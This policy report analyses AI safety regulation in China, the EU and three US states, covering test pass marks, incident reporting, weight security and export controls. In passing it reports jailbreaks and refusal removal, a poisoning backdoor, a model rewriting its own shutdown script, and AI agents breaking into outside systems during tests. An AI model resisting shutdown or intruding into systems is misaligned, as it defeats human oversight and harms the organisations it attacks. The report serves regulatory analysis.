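The "T" in GB/T means the standard is recommended, so ignoring it is not an offence in itself. But one of the standard's stated purposes is to support filing, so a provider that wants approval has little reason to use a different test.

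### The pass marks

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations, and seven concern individual rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
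|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not specified | No more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions that may draw out harmful content | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
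| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% rate for answers appear in the standard's main requirements. The other figures are in an appendix of reference methods. The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal or harmful content, and to answer all others.

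The test questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a provider cannot pass by blocking every political topic.

### An example: a chatbot takes the test

A company might submit a chatbot with a bank of 2,000 questions. An assessor draws 1,000 of them at random, and reviewers find at least one of the 31 risks in 63 of the answers, so 93.7% are acceptable. Software checks the answers to another random 1,000 questions and finds 92.9% acceptable. The chatbot also refuses 288 (96%) of the 300 questions that it should refuse.

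But it refuses 21 of 300 harmless questions, including one about an ethnic minority's wedding customs. This 7% refusal rate means the model fails, since it has to meet every target.

The company retrains the model to refuse less. On the second attempt, the model refuses only 12 harmless questions (4%), but it also refuses fewer harmful ones, 282 (94%), and fails again. To pass, it has to get better at telling the two kinds of question apart. This is a good requirement, because a model that refused everything would pass a test that counted only harmful answers.

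Because the scores are averages, a model could probably pass both tests while failing every question on promoting terrorism or extremism. The main bank needs only 50 such questions and the refusal bank only 20, so a model that handled all the others correctly would score about 97.5% on the main test and 96% on the refusal test. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company can use its own questions.

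### Security and political control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the SAMR standard, mostly chose "safety" because the text is mainly about preventing accidents and unforeseen problems, and less about deliberate abuse or sabotage.

The list of risks supports that reading, since it does not name malware or biological weapons. A tester could put a request for malware under "endangering national security" or other illegal content, but the standard does not require the question bank to include one. It does require at least 50 questions on a risk that includes harming China's national image. Some content rules do protect people from misuse, such as those on defamation and unauthorised use of a person's likeness.

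The standard also has requirements that clearly serve security. Providers must audit the software they build on, inspect models regularly for backdoors, monitor inputs for injection and adversarial attacks, and separate the training environment from the one used to serve users. None of these requirements has a pass mark. The assessor checks that the provider has a monitoring system for inputs, a way to detect attacks, and logs, but does not have to attack the model. An assistant could therefore pass even if it always followed instructions hidden in its user's email.

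The tests also do not involve an attacker who adapts. The assessor draws questions from an existing bank and does not have to rephrase one after the model refuses it. Providers should update the banks at least once a month and may add new jailbreaks, but the standard does not require them to. A fixed bank therefore has the same weakness as the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. A 90% pass mark is also weak protection against someone who can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

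### Training data and annotation

The standard is stronger on data provenance. Providers need records of the data they collect, and the assessor checks at least 1,000 items for details such as the time of collection and the source. Providers cannot use purchased data unless the seller gives commitments and supporting evidence about the data's source, quality and safety. The collection records could help an investigator trace poisoned pages, as under EN 304 223.

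The 5% limit would not stop the 250-document attack, because the gibberish in the documents is not illegal. A backdoor inspection might find the backdoor the attack creates, but the assessor checks only that the provider has a detection method and has used it. The assessor does not plant a backdoor to test whether the method works.

Two companion standards took effect on the same day. One of them, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), covers how providers collect, process and use training data. CSET translated a draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* and pointed out that the draft's definition of safety included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

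The other companion, SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), covers the tools, rules and staff used for annotation, which means adding labels or other information to training examples. The main standard bars annotators from reviewing their own work and requires at least one reviewer to approve every example meant to make the model's answers safer. These rules make it harder for one dishonest annotator to poison the data, although a reviewer looking for forbidden content could easily miss a harmless-looking trigger.

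### Labels on AI-made content

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. The technical part, SAMR's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), is mandatory, which is why its number, GB 45438-2025, has no "T". It covers labels that people can see or hear and hidden labels that software can read.

Under the accompanying CAC measures, the hidden label goes in the file's metadata and identifies the provider and the item. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them, so a screenshot can remove the hidden label.

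The measures partly make up for this by requiring platforms to check uploads. If a platform finds the hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If it finds no label but the user declares the content to be AI-made, it must mark the content as possibly AI-made. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it must mark the content as suspected to be AI-made. Users can obtain files without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling them, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months. These rules can help the public recognise fakes and officials find who made them, but they do not make a model harder to attack.

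### New rules in 2026

Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision, but it places no specific duty on companies. The amendments also raised the law's general penalties, to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious breaches of network security duties.

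On 8 May 2026, the CAC and two other government bodies issued guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes them as the first Chinese policy to treat agents as a separate subject rather than as another application of language models.

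Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026) lists security among the four main areas of China's guidelines on AI agents, along with plans for standards and protocols. Those standards would be a natural place for a hijacking test, because GB/T 45654 checks only what a model generates, which is weak evidence of whether an agent can be hijacked into sending money to a stranger.

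Another set of measures, covering companion chatbots and other human-like services, took effect on 15 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Zhao's *China's new AI rules* groups these measures with the agent guidelines and new ethics rules, and describes a shift from broad principles to more detailed rules based on risk.

### How well Chinese models resist attacks

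In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted tasks in 95–100% of tests that used public jailbreaks. American models did so in 5–12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own equipment, so the results do not reflect any filters on the company's public service.

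DeepSeek does not appear to have fixed the problem since. *Security Stress Test*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a jailbreak shared on social media for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on the next model, V4-Pro. Blocking public jailbreaks is one of the most basic precautions a developer can take, and a monthly update to the question bank could have caught this one.

In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested.

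In the same month, the security company F5 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 on an index of resistance to common prompt injection and jailbreak attacks. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 81.13, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score, 93.08. The two sets of tests used different attacks, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. The range of F5's scores suggests that buyers should test each model rather than judge it by its country of origin.

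Political control also varies by language. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking model was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The standard's question banks must cover every language a service supports, but this result suggests that developers concentrate on Chinese.

### What the rules can do once weights are public

The filing system regulates services, so anyone who downloads a model and offers it to the public in China has to comply as a provider. Someone who runs the model privately or abroad does not.

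The test's 90% pass mark still affects downloaded copies of a model. It applies to the model's output before any filtering, so developers have to train acceptable behaviour into the weights. However, CAISI warns that users who host a model themselves can remove its refusals, for example through abliteration, which alters the weights to suppress them.

The standard also covers models that run on phones and other devices. It requires these models to have a keyword filter, safety logs and a way to receive security patches. A phone maker can build these in, but someone who downloads only the weights can leave them out.

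Filters outside the model can make a large difference to test results. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test of a DeepSeek model by Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

The government has the most control before a developer releases the weights. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reports that the controls could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size. The proposal would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious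 code, according to AFP's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026).

The controls would probably not keep many weights private. They exclude technology that is already public and offer simpler licences for open-source releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). 玉渊谭天, an account linked to the state broadcaster, describes these licences as close to automatic in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. Companies have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, and DeepSeek and MiniMax were cleared within about a week, as Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

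In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and security. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considered the risks of recent releases acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change that judgment, because the state already monitors the platforms they would need to reach the public. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might change it. Those threats may still have seemed manageable in July, when the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the leading models shortly before its planned open release.

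Under its own policy, published on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek will approve a model's hosted service and the release of its weights separately. ChinaTechNews reports that the company will compare each candidate model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that the policy can restrict the release of weights.

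Separate approval makes sense because a company can add filters to a hosted service after release, but not to downloaded copies. The comparison with other models is less reassuring. A model no more capable than its rivals may add little risk, but if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next easier to justify.

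## EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The EU has postponed its security duty for high-risk systems, but it can already enforce separate duties on companies that make the most powerful AI models. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Under the legal definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on the model.

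### Which models the duties cover

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The Commission can also designate a model, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, as the law firm Steptoe explains.

Developers can estimate the figure by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold. The same model would fall below it if trained on half as many tokens.

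Computing power is a convenient test because a developer knows the figure before anyone has evaluated the model, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Better training methods can produce a very capable model below the threshold. To correct for this, a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criteria, and the Commission can change the criteria as technology develops, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm. Publishing a model's weights for free does not exempt its provider from Article 55.

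### The four duties

Under *Article 55*, a provider has to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
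- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity.

The first duty makes red-teaming compulsory, but the article does not specify how well a model must perform. The duties cover model misuse and weight theft more directly than data provenance, which the Act addresses mainly through a separate rule requiring summaries of training content.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as originally planned. The Digital Omnibus did not delay them. The Omnibus changes listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* concern high-risk systems and the new bans. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

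### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting. The Commission says the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies that Article 55 binds.

The Code is voluntary, but a provider that neither follows an approved code nor meets a harmonised standard must still show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance under Article 55. CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers. It considers the chapter far more demanding than industry practice at the time.

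A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will manage systemic risks. It then identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights, and describe how each could lead to harm.

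Next, the developer tests the model. The testers have to draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model attacks 20 simulated company networks. It breaks into three with simple instructions, and eight with better tools and repeated attempts. The developer should use the higher result. Outside evaluators also have to test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

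The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using capability tiers set in advance with a safety margin for test errors and for improvements that users may find later. If this developer's next tier began at ten networks, a score of eight would leave little margin, so applying the stronger safeguards planned for that tier would be sensible. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to reduce it before proceeding, or withhold, restrict or withdraw the model.

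The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. This cannot reasonably mean that safeguards must be unbreakable. The Code also requires developers to consider how they will release the model. A safety classifier, for instance, does little for a model with public weights.

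By the time it releases a model, the company normally has to give the AI Office a report explaining its tests and safeguards and why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. It has to keep the report up to date, which for its most capable models usually means updating it at least every six months.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. They run from the point when the company knows, or is reasonably certain, that its model was involved.

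| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

### Which thieves the weights must resist

The Code requires each company to set a security goal that specifies the attackers its defences are meant to stop. The idea draws on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels (SL), each based on the strongest attacker that a system could probably resist.

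| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

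Drafts of the Code set SL3 as the goal. The final text does not mention SL3 and requires protection against insiders, outside attackers without state backing, and any other attackers the company expects. The first two groups roughly correspond to SL3.

For example, the goal covers an attack in which a criminal group takes four months, spends $500,000 and bribes an engineer to copy the weights. A foreign intelligence service might assign 100 people for a year and plant hardware in servers on their way to the data centre. That is an SL4 attack, so the goal would cover it only if the company expected state attackers. A company that believes it has one of the world's best models should expect them, but the Code lets the company make that judgement first.

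Signatories have to encrypt model weights, restrict access to them and check the backgrounds of staff who have that access. They also have to guard against a model copying itself out of their systems and check training data for signs of tampering. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that the chapter covers physical security and insiders as well as computer security.

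The security commitment exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense for each model individually, because a thief would gain little beyond what anyone can download. But each release of a stronger open model reduces the number of closed models that signatories must protect.

### Who signed

Most leading Western developers signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, because it considered other parts harmful to innovation and objected in particular to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

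Meta must still comply with Article 55, and xAI with the Act's copyright and transparency duties, even though they refused to sign the parts of the code of practice that cover them. Refusing mainly changes how they have to prove compliance. The Commission can ask a signatory whether it kept specific promises, but it has to assess a non-signatory's methods from scratch.

### Enforcement since August 2026

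The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

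The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, found the Office very cooperative before the requests but thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

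In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said those questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine.

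OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests after their agents broke into outside organisations during tests. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Euronews, cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission says the scientific panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October.

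In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). So far, the only enforcement the Commission has made public is requests for information. It has not announced a fine or restricted a model under these rules.

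### Which incidents a company must report

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, but did not file a report on an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May, in part by looking for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' other claims. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

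The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, but does not explicitly mention hacking. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, does include serious cybersecurity breaches, but a failed attack may not count as a breach. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026) complain more broadly in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report.

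The Commission could settle much of this by publishing examples. A useful rule would require companies to report any case in which a model enters, or tries to enter, an outside system without permission. Companies would then report some harmless events, but regulators would hear about a failed attack before a similar one succeeded.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

These incidents happened during tests, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over them. The Commission disagrees and maintains that the duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

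The text partly supports each side. Article 55 explicitly covers risks from a model's development, and the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 binds providers, and the Act defines a provider partly by whether it places a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, thinks it is unclear how the Office's powers apply to an unreleased model.

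The Commission's case is stronger against companies that signed the Code. According to the law firm Kennedys, their frameworks should cover models still in development. If OpenAI or Anthropic promised to contain such models but failed, the Commission can ask why without first deciding whether a test model was on the market. Its case would be weakest against a company that had not signed the Code and used a powerful model only internally. A recall would achieve little in that case because the model would not have been released.

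### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

Critics often complain that developers set their own thresholds under the Code, as they did under the Seoul commitments. In the network test above, one developer might require stronger safeguards once a model breaks into ten of the 20 networks, while another might set the threshold at 16. A model that broke into eight would be close to the first company's threshold and well below the second's, although it would be equally dangerous whichever company developed it.

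The main difference from the Seoul commitments is that a regulator, the AI Office, can now challenge the second company. It can read the company's framework and model report, run its own tests and require better safeguards.

Letting developers propose the first threshold is also reasonable while the science is unsettled. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognises that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge", and a threshold written into law could be out of date before the next model is released. At first, a company knows its model better than anyone else, and it should have to explain its reasoning for the threshold it proposes.

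However, the strength of the reply depends on the regulator's capacity. In July, the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the Office had the legal powers it needed but required more political backing, money and technical expertise. Another difficulty, raised by Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, is that a provider can respond to a restriction by announcing that it has fixed the problem or switched to a different model.

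The Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this would help with systemic risks. Outsiders can therefore do little to make up for a weak regulator. The AI Office sees the full versions from every signatory, so it could start by comparing them. If one company's threshold for cyberattacks were much higher than its competitors', the Office could ask for the evidence behind it, test the model, and require stronger safeguards if the evidence was poor.

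## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

Like the EU's code of practice, the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let the largest developers write their own safety rules. Unlike the code, the laws are mandatory, and each state can seek a fine from a developer that breaks its own published rules.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois law's main duties do not apply until 2028. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a much narrower version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

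### Which companies the laws bind

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning.

Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with a frontier model still has to publish basic facts about it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and hide an incident without risking one of these fines.

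### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The three laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
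- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight excludes much ordinary misuse. If a criminal group closely directs a model while it attacks a power company, the attack does not fit the second item, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

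### What companies have to publish

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework covers ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards for each threshold, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and incident response. The developer must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

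California requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" these topics. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. This small difference in wording could help New York challenge a vague framework.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but must keep the full text for five years. Normally every three months, it sends the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, so officials can learn about some risks before a release.

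The laws differ more in how they check and enforce these duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that it occurred | 72 hours after having facts to support a reasonable belief that it occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
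| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

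### Who can safely report a problem

SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

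The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The version history on CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft protected employees generally. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) argues that late amendments like this one weakened the law.

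An engineer on an unrelated product who found unencrypted model weights on a shared drive would probably not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. California's general whistleblower law still covers such employees when they report breaches of SB 53, so they have the least protection when a company creates a danger without breaking any law.

Illinois uses the same narrow category, but its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also amends the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a breach of the act.

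### What an Illinois auditor can find

Neither California nor New York has an equivalent of Illinois's annual audit, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the work to be done on its premises and forbid copying.

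The audit checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law's transparency duties and with its own framework. For example, a company might promise in its framework that two people will approve every copy of the model weights. If an auditor found that 14 of the 200 copies examined had only one approver, the audit report would have to describe any material failure and recommend improvements. Without that promise, the auditor could report the 14 copies only as a weakness in internal controls, if at all.

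The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can ask for access, but even then the company may redact trade secrets and security details, so the officials who decide whether to seek a fine may see less than the auditor did.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030. The later start was meant to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, so Illinois will be the first of the three states to find out whether there are enough qualified auditors.

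### Theft, tampering and jailbreaks

The main security provision in all three laws requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Unlike the EU code, the laws do not set a minimum level of protection, so a company could comply by publishing and following a plan designed to stop only a lone amateur.

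The word "modification" covers an intruder who alters the weights directly. It fits data poisoning less well, because the developer's authorised training run is what changes the weights. None of the three laws requires records of where training data came from, although California has a separate disclosure law, AB 2013.

The incident rules are narrower still. A critical safety incident is any of the following:

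- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

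Even a universal jailbreak is therefore not reportable in itself. If someone used one to get expert help with a biological weapon that then killed 60 people, the developer would have to report the resulting harm. But if outside researchers found the same jailbreak before anyone misused it, the developer would not have to tell the state. The item on deception covers a model that deceives its developer, so it does not apply when a user tricks the model.

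### An example: stolen weights and no injuries

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased frontier model from a large developer covered by all three laws. The developer discovers the theft on 4 March 2027, when nobody has yet been hurt. On 25 May it learns that criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result.

| Law | After the theft on 4 March | After the company learns of the death on 25 May |
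|---|---|---|
| California | No incident report | Report by 9 June |
| New York | No incident report | Report by 28 May |
| Illinois | No incident report | Report by 28 May |

The first mandatory reports would reach New York and Illinois 85 days after the company discovered the theft, and California might not receive one for 97 days. If the company had signed the EU code, it would have had to tell the EU's AI Office by 9 March, so a California company could have to report stolen weights to the EU months before it had to tell its own state.

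The theft would still have some legal consequences in March. In California and New York, the attorney general could seek a fine if the company had not followed the security and incident plans in its framework. Illinois could not, because its requirement to follow the framework starts in 2028. All three states would prohibit the company from misleading the public about how it was managing any catastrophic risk from the theft. California and Illinois would also protect employees responsible for such risks if they reported a serious danger.

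SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, and theft of model weights counts if it causes loss of property. Stolen weights might therefore meet the definition even if no one is injured. However, the definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not require the company to report anything.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a better rule for reporting safety incidents. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to model weights, critical failures of controls and unauthorised use of a model as possible safety incidents under that version, even if nobody was injured. The company in the example might have had to report by 7 March, and a serious jailbreak might also have been reportable. The earlier version also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according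 to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the March amendment brought New York's law closer to California's and could make it easier for companies to comply with both. But the laws would have been just as consistent if California had adopted New York's original definition. A report of a stolen model is most useful to a regulator while there is still time to alert likely victims. New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it may be able to restore some of what the amendment removed.

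### SB 53's first year

SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks but does not create a public register of them. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders do not know how many the Office of Emergency Services has received. Starting in January 2027, the office must produce annual reports with anonymized, aggregated information.

The first public allegation that a company had violated California's AI safety law came in February 2026 and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities,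 and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that this model lacked it. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous, though Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought it was clear. The Midas Project also doubted that the tests could rule out such autonomy. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public since.

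The dispute shows that making companies' own promises binding gives cautious companies a reason to write vague ones, because a precise promise gives the attorney general something to enforce. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. New York's requirement for detail should help a little, and regulators could help more by publishing examples of promises that are specific enough.

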